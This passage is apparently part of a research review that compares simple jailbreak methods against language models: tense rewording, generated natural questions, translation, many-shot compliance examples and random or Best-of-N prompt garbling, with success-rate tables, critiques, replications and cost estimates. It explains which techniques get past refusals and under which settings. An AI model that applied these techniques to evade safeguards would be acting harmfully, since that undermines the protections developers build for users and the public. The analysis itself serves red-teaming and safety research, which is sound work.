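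The weakness extends to image generators. *PAST2HARM* (Mukhopadhyay, 2026) tested Google's Nano Banana Pro, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and the open-weight SD-XL. Past-tense rewording without feedback succeeded on 33.8% of requests on average. The paper's headline rates of 67% to 100% come from a version that uses each refusal to write the next prompt, so that version isn't a simple jailbreak. Future-tense rewording again succeeded less often than past-tense rewording.

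### Natural questions on the same subject

In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2025) tested whether ordinary questions, written with no intention of tricking a model, would also get past refusals. This was a broader search for gaps in refusal training than changing the tense of a request, which might be an isolated weakness.

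Addepalli and colleagues' method, ReG-QA (Response Guided Question Augmentation), works backwards from answers. A model without safety training first answers the forbidden request in many ways. GPT-4o then writes questions that would lead to each harmful answer. This produces about 1,000 questions for each original request, and none of the instructions mention jailbreaking. For comparison, they also had GPT-4o paraphrase each original request 1,000 times.

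They applied both methods to the 100 JailbreakBench requests, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The table shows results at temperature 0. The third and fourth columns give the share of requests for which at least one of the 1,000 questions drew an unsafe reply. The last two give the average number of successful questions per 1,000.

| Model | Original request, one try | ReG-QA, any of 1,000 | Paraphrases, any of 1,000 | ReG-QA, successes per 1,000 | Paraphrases, successes per 1,000 |
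|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 89% | 67% | 36 | 22 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 91% | 53% | 19 | 15 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0% | 89% | 68% | 45 | 25 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 29% | 99% | 92% | 123 | 264 |
| Mistral 7B | 35% | 97% | 91% | 95 | 357 |

ReG-QA's 89% success rate on GPT-4o is close to the 88% from the past-tense study, but ReG-QA reached it because it had 1,000 tries. A single ReG-QA question succeeded 3.6% of the time on average, while a single past-tense rewording succeeded 57% of the time.

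Repeating the original requests would not have produced the same result. When Addepalli and colleagues sent each one to GPT-4o 100 times at temperature 0.5, only 3% of the requests ever drew an unsafe reply. Some of the successful wordings also worked repeatedly. In a separate test at temperature 1, which counted a question only if it worked in at least three of four tries, ReG-QA succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-4, compared with 41% for paraphrases.

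On the two older models in the table, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral 7B, paraphrases succeeded more often per question than ReG-QA did. These models often answered the original requests, so a close paraphrase was enough. Addepalli and colleagues suspect that the other three models had seen the JailbreakBench requests during training. If so, those models learned to refuse particular wordings better than the underlying requests, and a benchmark of familiar requests will make them look safer than they are.

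The study is convincing as a test of how far refusals generalise, but what an attacker would gain is less clear. The judge was given the new question and its reply, not the original request, so a reply counted as a success may answer only a related question. ReG-QA also starts with a model that has already answered the forbidden request, so an attacker using it would often already have the information.

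### Rewording on newer models

Maple and colleagues caution that older attacks may have worked better on the models in the original papers than they do on newer models. The evidence on rewording mostly supports this, although few studies have repeated the original experiments on recent models.

Fang and colleagues ran all their rebuilt attacks on ten models, including GPT-5.1 from late 2025. The three attacks that mainly reword the request, including the past-tense method, averaged 39.3% across the models, the lowest average of any group they reported. Attacks that put the request into a formal structure such as code averaged 66.0%.

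Their results also put rough limits on the past-tense method's success rate on GPT-5.1. It is one of five attacks that draw several candidate prompts, which averaged 50.9% on that model. Two of the five scored 94% and 90%, so the other three, including the past-tense method, averaged about 24%. The past-tense method's own rate could therefore be anywhere from zero to about 70%, too wide a range to show whether GPT-5.1 still has the weakness.

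More recently, Luo and Han tested persuasive rewording, in which a helper model adds an argument for answering the request. They allowed up to 80 queries per request. On GPT-4o, persuasion succeeded on 41% of requests, compared with 11% for the plain requests sent the same number of times. On Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, it succeeded on 3%, compared with 9% for the plain requests.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) tested persuasion on three newer Claude models. It counted an attempt as a success only if at least four of five judges found the reply harmful. The success rates were 3.00% on Opus 4.8, 0.42% on Fable 5 and 7.63% on Fable 5.1. These are shares of all attempts, not of requests, so they can't be compared directly with the any-success rates above. The rise from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 shows that a newer version can be more vulnerable to persuasion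 than the one before it.

### Translation into rarely used languages

Developers do much of their safety training in English, so another early idea was to translate the request into a low-resource language. *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound* (2026) reports that, in the first studies, this got past safeguards built around English but tended to make the replies less relevant as well as more harmful. Nguyen and colleagues saw this loss of relevance when they read 50 of Vicuna's replies from the experiment that gave success rates of 96.0% with phrase matching and 2.7% with a stricter judge. In 31 of them, the model had only translated the request back into English. Luo and Han tested a translation attack called MultiJail with up to 36 queries per request. It succeeded for 71% to 100% of requests on four older models but for none on GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4, although 8% and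 6% of the plain requests succeeded on those two models, respectively.

Translation can still reduce refusals without producing useful answers. In *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire* (2025), a version of GPT-4o from August 2024 refused only 54% of malware requests in low-resource languages, and o1-preview refused 65%. These figures don't necessarily conflict with the zero from Luo and Han, since a reply that isn't a refusal may still be useless. In *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?*, Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter (2025) tested six models in ten languages and found that models were safer in widely used languages when the harmful request was plain, but more vulnerable in those languages when it came with a jailbreak, possibly because a jailbreak works only if the model understands it.

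### Examples of compliance

An attacker can also leave the request unchanged and put examples before it. Language models can learn a task from a few examples in the prompt without changes to their weights, which researchers call in-context learning. In *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model could learn to comply with harmful requests in the same way.

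The In-Context Attack puts a series of made-up exchanges before the real request. In each one, someone asks for something forbidden and the assistant provides it. The exchanges needn't be about the same subject as the request. For the model that refuses lemon cake recipes, the prompt would show the assistant giving other forbidden recipes before the user asks about lemon cake.

Wei and colleagues drew 20 harmful requests at random from AdvBench and used GCG on Vicuna to produce the harmful answers. They used the same examples for every request and every target model, repeated the procedure three times and averaged the results. They judged the replies with phrase matching and a trained classifier, and a person decided the cases where the two disagreed.

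Wei and colleagues describe the attack as needing a single forward pass, meaning one run of the model on its input. GCG needs hundreds of runs to build each prompt. A model actually runs once for every token it writes, so "single" here means that the attacker sends one finished prompt without searching for a better one. This count leaves out the work of producing the examples, which in this study involved GCG, but an attacker has to do that only once.

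The success rate depended heavily on the number of examples:

| Number of examples | GPT-4, AdvBench | GPT-4, HarmBench | Vicuna 7B, AdvBench | Llama 2 7B, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 11% | 1% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 11% | 8% | 0% |
| 5 | 1% | 12% | 45% | 12% |
| 10 | 46% | 32% | 87% | 58% |
| 15 | 79% | 55% | 89% | not run |
| 20 | 81% | 65% | not run | not run |

The gaps are there because the smaller models could take in only 4,096 tokens at once, which wasn't enough for 20 examples. Llama 2 had room for just ten because of its long system prompt.

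On GPT-4, the attack almost never worked with five examples but worked nearly half the time with ten. A tester who had stopped at five would have concluded that GPT-4 was immune. These rates don't come from picking the best of many replies, so the 81% indicates a stronger attack than the same figure would if one success in many tries were enough.

The AdvBench figure may still be somewhat too high. The examples also came from AdvBench, which contains near-duplicates, so some test requests may have closely resembled an example the model had just been shown. The HarmBench figure of 65% is probably a better guide to how well the attack works on unfamiliar requests. Even there, 20 examples raised the success rate by 54 percentage points over plain requests. Wei and colleagues also give a theorem on how many examples an attacker needs, and they found that examples of refusals make a model more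 likely to refuse.

### From twenty examples to hundreds

Newer models can take in far more text, which let Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) extend the method to hundreds of made-up exchanges in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*. *Structural Jailbreaks Generalize but Do Not Compound* reports that success in their experiments followed a power law up to hundreds of examples.

Under a power law, each doubling of the number of examples multiplies the result by the same factor. If 32 examples get the lemon cake recipe 5% of the time and the factor is 2, then 64 examples would get it 10% of the time, 128 would get it 20% and 256 would get it 40%. The curve has to flatten at some point because a success rate can't exceed 100%. Still, an attack that looks harmless with a few examples may become effective with many, and the results at small numbers give some warning of this.

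The GPT-4 results from 2023 don't follow such a curve. The success rate on AdvBench rose 46-fold when the number of examples increased from five to ten, then less than doubled from ten to twenty. Because the rate can jump over such a short range, a test with few examples may not reveal that the attack works much better with slightly more.

### Retests with examples

Short sets of examples seem to have lost most of their effect on leading models. In *LLMs Caught in the Crossfire*, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o refused 100% of malware requests under the In-Context Attack, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 96%, and o1-preview refused 93%. In *Involuntary In-Context Learning*, an April 2026 study from the security company Adversa AI, Polyakov and Kuznetsov put harmful examples in plain question-and-answer form before requests to GPT-5.4. None of the attempts succeeded, but each condition used only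 five requests, sent ten times each, so a true success rate of a few per cent could have gone unnoticed.

Nguyen and colleagues tried the In-Context Attack with 20 examples on three small open-weight models. According to their stricter judge, it succeeded on 44% of requests to Vicuna, 2% to Qwen3 8B and none to Llama 2. Without the attack, Vicuna answered 24% of the requests.

The zero for Llama 2 is only weak evidence against the 58% that Wei and colleagues got with ten examples. Nguyen and colleagues ran Llama 2 and Vicuna with room for 2,048 tokens, and Wei and colleagues could fit no more than 15 examples into twice that space. Unless Nguyen and colleagues' examples were much shorter, many of them never reached the model.

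In *For Research Purpose Only*, He and Li (2026) compared their own attack with many-shot jailbreaking that used 256 examples. They used 50 requests from AdvBench, with two judges, and 80 from HarmBench.

| Model | AdvBench, GPT-4 judge | AdvBench, Llama Guard | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0% | 10% | 0% |
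| Qwen2.5 7B | 14% | 10% | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54% | 50% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64% | 68% | 71% |

The method never succeeded on the two OpenAI models and almost never on Kimi-K2.5 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but it succeeded on about half of the AdvBench requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro and about two-thirds of those to Claude Sonnet 4.5. He and Li don't list results for plain requests alongside these, but another long-context attack in the same comparison scored 2% or less on Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the model evidently doesn't answer such requests readily. The zeros are less certain than the high figures, because researchers have little reason to tune a rival method for each model, and better examples might have succeeded more often.

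Some developers therefore seem to have dealt with many-shot jailbreaking, but others had not by the time of these models, which date from 2025 and early 2026. The open-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.5 resisted the attack much better than two of the three leading commercial models, so resources alone don't explain the difference.

A model that resists examples can still comply when a request is reworded. GPT-4o gave no harmful answers after 256 examples of compliance, but in the replication by Fang and colleagues it complied with 84% of requests when only their tense was changed.

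## Experiments with random changes to the prompt

In random augmentation, a short program makes random changes to a request and sends each garbled version to the model. For example, a request for the forbidden lemon cake might become "lmon cke recipe". The method doesn't require a helper model or a feel for language, as rewording does, or a source of examples of compliance. Two studies from late 2024 found that it works, but they reached different conclusions about whether it works better than resending the clean request.

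### The Stochastic Monkeys experiments

In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega and colleagues tested 17 open-weight models, three of which had extra training against attacks. They made 25 independent random changes to each of the 450 requests in their version of SORRY-Bench. The models ran with greedy decoding and no system prompt, so any differences between a model's replies to the same request came from the changes.

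The experiments used six kinds of random change, each involving a number of characters equal to 5% of the request's length. Three inserted a single string of random characters at the start, at the end or somewhere in between. The other three replaced, added or deleted individual characters scattered through the request. A classifier released with SORRY-Bench judged each reply against the original request. To allow for the classifier's mistakes, success required at least one, two or three compliant replies out of 25, depending on the kind of change.

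The table gives the success rate for the unchanged request and the gains in percentage points. Each of the two middle columns is an average over three kinds of change.

| Model | Unchanged request | Inserted strings | Scattered characters | Best single kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15.1% | +4.6 | +13.6 | +14.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.6% | +1.8 | +12.1 | +16.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0% | +3.8 | +7.0 | +11.6 |
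| Phi 3 Small | 16.7% | +6.8 | +20.2 | +21.3 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 46.7% | +9.8 | +19.1 | +21.6 |
| Vicuna 7B | 41.3% | +10.0 | +18.6 | +20.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 65.3% | +17.6 | +20.4 | +20.9 |
| Zephyr 7B | 85.6% | +8.3 | +10.7 | +11.1 |

Of these, only the Llama, Phi and Qwen models had explicit safety training, according to Vega and colleagues. The most effective kind of change raised the attack success rate on those models by 11.6 to 21.6 percentage points. Deleting characters was the most effective kind on five of the eight models.

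Scattered changes worked better than inserted strings on every model. Vega and colleagues suggest that scattered changes alter how the request splits into tokens, so the model receives something unlike the requests it was trained to refuse. An inserted string, they think, leaves the rest of the request intact, and the model can mostly ignore the string. Consistent with this, making the changes stronger increased the gains from scattered changes but hardly affected those from inserted strings.

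Under greedy decoding, the unchanged request effectively got one try and the garbled one got 25, so these gains don't separate the effect of the garbling from the effect of the extra tries.

PAIR, which uses a second model to improve each prompt, did much better than random changes with a similar number of tries. When one compliant reply counted as success, PAIR raised the success rate on Llama 3 8B by 75 percentage points with 27 tries, compared with 25 percentage points for the best random change. But PAIR often softens the request to avoid a refusal, while a few typing errors don't change its meaning. Vega and colleagues give an example in which the judge accepted the replies to both PAIR's prompt and the randomly changed one, although the reply to PAIR's prompt was closer to constructive criticism than to the requested insult.

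### Model size and quantisation

Larger models tended to comply less, though there were exceptions. Averaged over the six kinds of change, the success rate was 55.6% for Vicuna 7B and 46.2% for Vicuna 13B. But in the Phi 3 family the largest model had the highest rate, 48.2%, and Qwen 2 7B had a higher rate (61.1%) than Qwen 2 1.5B (48.2%).

Much of this difference existed before the prompts were changed. Vicuna 13B's rate was 9.3 points below the 7B version's for unchanged requests and 9.4 points below it for changed ones. The larger model refused more of the unchanged requests, but the random changes weakened its refusals about as much as the smaller model's.

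Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it can run on cheaper hardware. Storing both the weights and the intermediate values in 8 bits changed the success rates by less than five points. Storing the weights in 4 bits had a larger effect on most models. On Llama 3 8B, the average success rate rose by 10.5 points for changed requests but by only 1.1 points for unchanged ones. A developer who tested the compressed model only with unchanged requests would have missed nearly all of the increase.

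Using 4-bit weights barely changed how often Llama 2 and Zephyr complied, but Qwen 2 7B complied about 13 points less often. Vega and colleagues suspect that Qwen's replies had simply become worse.

### GPT-4o

In November 2024, Vega and colleagues ran the same test on GPT-4o. Deleting characters raised the success rate by 9.3 points, and the other five kinds of change raised it by 2.7 to 5.3.

They describe GPT-4o as much safer than the open-weight models, but it was safer only in the sense that random changes to the prompt raised its compliance rate by less. GPT-4o already complied with 34.9% of the unchanged requests, so deletion brought its total to 44.2%, compared with 40.0% for Llama 3 8B. SORRY-Bench includes fairly mild requests, such as those for medical or legal advice, and GPT-4o may have been more willing to answer them.

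### Best-of-N jailbreaking

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) gave the attacker far more tries. Their program shuffles letters within words, switches letters between upper and lower case, and replaces a few characters with their neighbours in the computer's character table. Applying all three changes together garbles the text much more than the single changes in the other study, but a person can still read it.

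The program sends one garbled version of the prompt after another until a reply is harmful or it has made 10,000 tries. Best-of-N is still a simple jailbreak because the replies don't affect how the next version is garbled.

Hughes and colleagues used 159 direct requests from HarmBench and set the temperature to 1. GPT-4o judged the replies, and the researchers then read every reply it had flagged. They counted a reply as a success if it gave information relevant to the request, even if incomplete. They turned off Google's optional safety filter for Gemini, since an attacker would do the same.

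| Model | 100 tries | 500 tries | 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 66.0% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.1% | 80.6% | 94.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41.2% | 56.6% | 78.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 65.8% | 80.1% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18.4% | 35.2% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11.1% | 23.5% | 49.7% |

The well-known figures of 89% for GPT-4o and 78% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet are the shares of requests for which at least one of 10,000 tries succeeded. A single unchanged request succeeded 0.6% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and never on Gemini 1.5 Pro, but these one-try rates are a poor baseline for an attack with thousands of tries. The 2025 NeurIPS version of *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* repeats the 89% and 78% figures and adds that the method also works on reasoning models such as o1.

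The method also works with images and speech. Hughes and colleagues put the requests into images as text with random fonts, colours and sizes, and got GPT-4o to comply with 56% of them. When they used spoken requests and randomly changed the speed, pitch and background noise, the voice version of GPT-4o complied with about 71%. Both tests allowed up to 7,200 tries.

Random changes also work well when combined with examples of compliance. Without random changes, a prompt with 100 made-up exchanges showing compliance succeeded on only 6.3% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With random changes added, the attack reached a success rate of 74% after 274 tries. Random changes alone took about 6,000 tries to reach that rate.

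Some requests were consistently harder than others. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests for each model by how many tries each took, and the rankings for most pairs of models correlated at 0.6 to 0.8. They found no clear link between the subject of a request and the changes that worked on it.

### Sending a successful prompt again

A garbled prompt that has worked once often fails the next time. Hughes and colleagues sent each successful prompt another 100 times, but their paper gives conflicting figures for how often it worked again. The figure is about 20% in the introduction and 30% for text in a later section. A table caption gives 32% at temperature 1 and 47% at temperature 0, but the table's six entries average 28.6% and 32.8% respectively.

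The entries are probably the best guide because they give a separate result for each model. At temperature 1, they range from 14.9% for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 46.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The introduction's lower figure may include images and speech, for which successful prompts were less reliable. The 47% figure looks like a mistake, since only two of the six models exceeded it, both slightly.

All the averages are below 50%, so even with most successful prompts, the model usually doesn't comply. At temperature 0, the prompts work either nearly every time or almost never.

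Hughes and colleagues conclude that the attack exploits randomness and doesn't discover reliable harmful patterns. But some garbled versions of a request must be much more likely to work than others. Successful versions worked again 29% of the time when resent, which is high for requests that often took hundreds of tries to succeed. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, nearly half of the requests that eventually succeeded needed more than 100 tries. If every version of such a request had the same small chance of working, resending the successful one would almost never work.

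In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) made 100 randomly changed versions of each of 400 AdvBench requests and drew 300 replies to every version, using two Qwen 2.5 models. Most of these tests added noise to the numbers that represent the prompt inside the model, which requires access to the model's weights. A test with garbled text showed the same general pattern.

Each version of the prompt had its own chance of success. In a typical fit for the 3B model, the average chance is about 5%, with most versions well below that and a few far above it. Under that fit, a version that had worked once would work again about 15% of the time, three times as often as an untried one.

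The percentages are unreliable. In a blind check of 500 replies, people found only 14% of those that Biroli's main judge had flagged as jailbreaks to be harmful, so the judge was mostly measuring something milder than harm. However, Biroli's model of the attack made similarly accurate predictions with a stricter judge, so the pattern is more reliable than the percentages.

### Fresh changes or more replies

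Because versions differ so much, an attacker does better by changing the prompt on each try than by resending one garbled version. Suppose half of all garbled lemon cake requests get the recipe 20% of the time and the other half never do. If the attacker sends ten new versions once each, each try has an average success chance of 10%, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If the attacker sends one version ten times, that chance is 89% for a version that can work and 0% for one that can't, which averages 45%. Biroli shows that, for the same number of tries, making a new change each time is never worse than resending one changed prompt.

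The same formula gives the chance of at least one success in K tries whether an attacker sends the clean request repeatedly or sends a fresh garbled version each time. In the first case, p is the clean request's chance of success per reply, and in the second it is the average chance over all garbled versions. For a given request, garbling therefore helps only if that average is higher than the clean request's chance. For a given average, differences between garbled versions don't affect the result, as Biroli also notes for attacks that draw one reply per version. Hughes and colleagues suggest that random changes work by making the model's output more varied, but more variety helps only if it raises the average chance of success. It can easily do so when the model always refuses the clean request, but when the model often answers that request anyway, garbling may just make it harder to understand.

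### Where the two studies clash

Vega and colleagues also ran their test at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0, where an unchanged request can get 25 different replies. The next table adds their reported gains, averaged over the six kinds of change, to the rates for unchanged requests.

| Model | Greedy, unchanged | Greedy, changed | 0.7, unchanged | 0.7, changed | 1.0, unchanged | 1.0, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
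| Llama 2 7B | 15.1% | 24.2% | 23.6% | 24.9% | 26.0% | 26.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.6% | 30.5% | 38.7% | 35.6% | 44.9% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.0% | 19.4% | 23.6% | 19.2% | 34.0% | 19.2% |
| Phi 3 Small | 16.7% | 30.2% | 33.3% | 32.7% | 40.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 46.7% | 61.1% | 71.6% | 64.6% | 77.3% | 69.5% |
| Vicuna 7B | 41.3% | 55.6% | 76.7% | 58.8% | 87.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 65.3% | 84.3% | 89.3% | 86.4% | 91.6% | 88.6% |
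| Zephyr 7B | 85.6% | 95.1% | 97.1% | 95.5% | 98.0% | 95.7% |

The original caption labels the unchanged column a one-try rate. At the two higher temperatures, however, the column must show the rate over 25 replies, because the study describes the comparison that way and Vicuna's rate could hardly rise from 41% to 87% with single replies.

Under greedy decoding, random changes helped on every model. At temperature 1, they did worse on average than resending the unchanged request on every model except Llama 2, where the difference was 0.3 points. For Llama 3 8B, a gain of 6.9 points under greedy decoding became a loss of 6.5 at temperature 1.

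Hughes and colleagues got the opposite result. They sent each clean request 500 times at temperature 1 and compared the results with those from 500 garbled versions. In their text, they report success rates for the garbled versions of 24% on Gemini 1.5 Pro (3.5 times the rate for the clean requests), 56% on GPT-4o (22 times) and 68% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet (3.5 times).

The paper seems to have swapped GPT-4o and Claude here, because its results table lists about 66% for GPT-4o and 57% for Claude after 500 tries. If the names are switched back, roughly 7% of the clean requests succeeded on Gemini, 19% on GPT-4o and 2.5% on Claude. The 19% is also more consistent with the 11% that Luo and Han found after sending GPT-4o plain requests up to 80 times, though they used different requests. With either labeling, garbled requests succeeded far more often than clean ones.

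### Reasons for the difference

Part of the conflict comes from averaging over six kinds of change, including inserted random strings, which Hughes and colleagues didn't use. At temperature 1, adding a random string at the start or end of the request did worse than plain resampling on all eight models, by 1.8 to 24.2 points. Both methods counted as successful if at least one of 25 replies complied, so the counting rule can't explain the difference.

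The counting rule matters for scattered changes. An unchanged request counted as a success if one of its 25 replies complied, while a request with added or deleted characters needed two compliant replies and one with replaced characters needed three. Vega and colleagues also report results that require only one compliant reply for every request. Under that rule, scattered changes beat plain resampling at temperature 1 on five of the eight models, by 3.6 to 20.0 points. They tied on Zephyr and did worse on Llama 3.1 and Vicuna. On Llama 3 8B, they went from 0.3 points below resampling under the stricter rule to 10.0 points above it.

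Neither rule is quite fair. If one reply out of 25 is enough to count as a success, the judge has 25 chances to make a mistake, and human checks found more mistakes for requests with scattered changes than for unchanged ones. But if the checks on unchanged requests used greedy decoding, the study's default, all 25 replies to each request were the same. The checks would then have missed the additional mistakes that occur when those replies vary, and the uneven rule would favour plain resampling. The true effect of scattered changes probably lies between the two results.

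The number of tries could also reverse the ranking. Suppose that, when the request is clean, a model gives each of 40 forbidden recipes 10% of the time and never gives another 60. When the request is garbled, it gives each of the 100 recipes 1.5% of the time. After 25 tries, the clean requests have produced about 37 recipes and the garbled ones about 31. After 100 tries, the clean requests have reached their maximum of 40, while the garbled ones have produced about 78. Garbling would therefore help an attacker with 500 tries but not one with 25.

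The strength of the changes may also matter. *Latent Undertow* (2026) compared three models' replies to clean requests and to requests with ordinary typing errors. It reports that the errors changed the decision to refuse in 27 of 294 harmful cases, 15 towards compliance and 12 towards refusal. Light errors therefore had almost no effect on the average refusal rate, which is what matters over repeated tries. When Biroli increased the noise on one Qwen model, the median chance of success per try rose from 0.1% to about 4%, then levelled off as stronger noise began to destroy the request itself.

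### Replications

*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the best test so far of random changes against plain resampling. Both methods got 100 tries on each of 100 HarmBench requests, with the same judge and a temperature of 1. The model was Llama 3.1 8B, on which Vega and colleagues had found that random changes did badly.

Plain resampling succeeded on 52 of the 100 requests, a new paraphrase for each try on 69, and the Best-of-N changes on 89. The choice of model therefore can't explain why the two 2024 studies disagree. The disagreement could still come from the stronger changes, the larger number of tries, the different requests or the judge, all of which this experiment changed at once.

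A gap of 37 requests is too large to be due to chance, but the judge is a weak point. Zhang and colleagues checked it against human labels on 100 replies, none of which came from a Best-of-N attack. If it made more mistakes on replies to garbled text, the measured gap would be larger than the real one. On a larger set of replies from their experiments, it agreed with a second automatic judge only 87.6% of the time.

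In the same study, the attack's success rate varied between models. Without any defence, a single garbled request succeeded 11.3% of the time on Llama 3.1 8B, 17.4% on Qwen 2.5 7B and 4.3% on Gemma 2 9B. After 100 tries, the success rates were 89%, 92% and 62%.

*Defense Against the Dark Prompts* (2025) reports an earlier rerun with a lower success rate per try. The rerun sent 5,000 garbled versions of each of the 159 original requests to Llama 3 8B, and the judge counted 26,946 of the 795,000 replies (3.4%) as successes. It used milder changes than the run by Zhang and colleagues, as well as a different model and judge, so it isn't clear which difference explains the lower rate.

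Google tried a version of the method on a related problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads on a user's behalf. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that random changes of case and missing vowels made one such instruction eight times as successful against Gemini 2.0. The testers ran 100 steps and kept the version with the highest measured success. Because they used feedback to choose that version, the result doesn't show how well random changes would work without it.

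Overall, the evidence favours Hughes and colleagues' view that heavy garbling works better than plain resampling over a hundred or more tries, at least for models that usually refuse the clean request. With only a few typing errors and 25 tries, plain resampling works about as well and sometimes better. None of the direct comparisons used a model newer than 2024, so the size of the advantage on the leading models of 2026 is unknown.

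### The advice to restrict greedy decoding

Vega and colleagues advise companies to consider restricting greedy decoding in their programming interfaces. They argue that sampling usually makes replies safer, while greedy decoding consistently helps the attack, but their own results don't support this.

The gain from random changes falls at higher temperatures because unchanged requests succeed more often. Changed requests also succeed more often. Their success rate was lowest under greedy decoding for seven of the eight models in the table above, and nearly the same at all three settings for Llama 3.1. If one compliant reply counts as a success for every kind of change, the rate was lowest under greedy decoding for all eight.

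An attacker who couldn't use greedy decoding could send the clean request 25 times instead. On Vicuna at temperature 1, this succeeded on 87.3% of requests, compared with 55.6% for garbled requests under greedy decoding. Hughes and colleagues also found that Best-of-N worked better at temperature 1 than at temperature 0 on every model they tested with text, by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points. A company that followed the advice would push attackers towards settings where their attacks succeed more often.

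A better argument for restricting greedy decoding is that it makes a successful prompt repeatable. At temperature 0, some of the garbled prompts worked almost every time, so one person could find such a prompt and share it. At temperature 1, most recipients would have to try it more than once.

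## Cost comparisons between methods

The number of tries is only part of what a jailbreak requires. An attacker also needs the right access, has to prepare the prompts, may need skill or a second language model, and pays for computing time or for each call to a company's model. The resulting answer may also be of little use.

The table compares five simple methods. The query numbers come from the main experiments and aren't the minimum an attacker needs. The skill row is a rough judgement, because researchers, not novices, ran these experiments.

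| Cost | Sampling settings | Prefilling | Rewording | Examples of compliance | Random augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Control of the settings | Control of the start of the reply | Black-box | Black-box, with room for a long prompt | Black-box |
| Preparation | Almost none | An opening for each request | A new wording for each try | One reusable set of harmful examples | A short program |
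| Skill | Very low | Low | Low | Moderate, to get the examples | Low |
| Helper model | None | Optional | Optional, but usual in studies | Optional | None |
| Queries per request | 392 | 1 to 115 | 20 to 1,000 | 1 | 25 to 10,000 |
| Computing time | One reply per try | About a second per opening, plus the reply | A rewrite and a reply per try | A long prompt to process, plus the reply | One reply per try |
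| Money | No published figure | No published figure | No published figure | Rises with prompt length | About $9 for 100 tries on GPT-4o |
| Usefulness of answers | Falls when text becomes incoherent | Falls if the model has to skip its reasoning | May answer a related question instead | Mostly preserved in one test | Keeps the request's meaning, but accuracy unmeasured |

No method is easiest by every measure. Prefilling can succeed in one try, but only for someone who controls the start of the model's reply. Random augmentation works through an ordinary chat window but may need thousands of tries.

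Comparisons often leave out preparation. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) gives the extreme case of a list of ready-made jailbreaks, which would count as needing no computation however much work went into writing it. Such a list may also quickly become less useful, since developers are likely to patch newer models against it.

### The timing experiment

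In *Stochastic Monkeys at Play*, Vega and colleagues compared how long random augmentation, PAIR and DeepInception took to run against Llama 2 7B Chat. In PAIR, a second model rewrites the prompt after each failure. DeepInception, published in 2023, is a template that places the request inside a story within a story. To get the lemon cake recipe, an attacker would ask for a story whose characters make up another story, in which someone works out how to bake the cake.

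Vega and colleagues used DeepInception, a simple jailbreak, 25 times per request, randomly varying the setting, the number of characters and the number of nested stories. They measured the total running time, including the time to generate the replies, and divided it by the number of queries.

| Method | Time per query | Queries per request | Time per request | Gain in success rate | Time per additional success |
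|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random augmentation | 0.14 s | 25 | 3.5 s | 25.3 points | 13.8 s |
| DeepInception | 0.36 s | 25 | 9.0 s | 66.2 points | 13.6 s |
| PAIR | 0.59 s | 27 | 15.9 s | 83.8 points | 19.0 s |

The last column is the time per request divided by the gain. *TRACE* (2026) similarly defines the cost per successful jailbreak as the average effort per request divided by the success rate. The table counts only additional successes because the attacker could have got the others by sending the unchanged request once.

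Random augmentation was more than four times as fast per query as PAIR and 2.6 times as fast as DeepInception. It was only 1.4 times as fast as PAIR per additional success, and no faster than DeepInception. Much of DeepInception's extra time went into longer replies, which averaged 636 tokens, compared with 341 for random augmentation.

The comparison favors random augmentation because it uses the average time over six kinds of random change but the gain from only the most successful kind. With the average gain of 14.6 points, random augmentation takes 24 seconds per point gained, more than PAIR.

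Another weakness is that all three gains count a request as a success if the judge accepted even one reply. With the thresholds that Vega and colleagues set using human labels, the best gain from random changes falls to 14.7 points, which again gives about 24 seconds. They didn't calibrate the judge for PAIR or DeepInception, so nobody knows how far those gains would fall.

The calculation also counts every try, including those after a success. An attacker who stopped at the first useful reply would probably save the most with PAIR and DeepInception, which succeed on more requests. But both methods needed the opening of a compliant reply for each request. Vega and colleagues wrote 20 examples by hand, had a model generate the rest, and checked all 450. The timing leaves out this manual work.

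They measured time only on Llama 2, but they reported gains on seven other models of similar size. If the times were the same on those models, random changes would take the least time of the three methods on all seven, at 9 to 27 seconds per additional success. PAIR would take 19 to 111 seconds. On Llama 3.1 8B, random changes and PAIR would differ by about a second, while DeepInception would take 115 seconds because it raised the success rate by 7.8 points.

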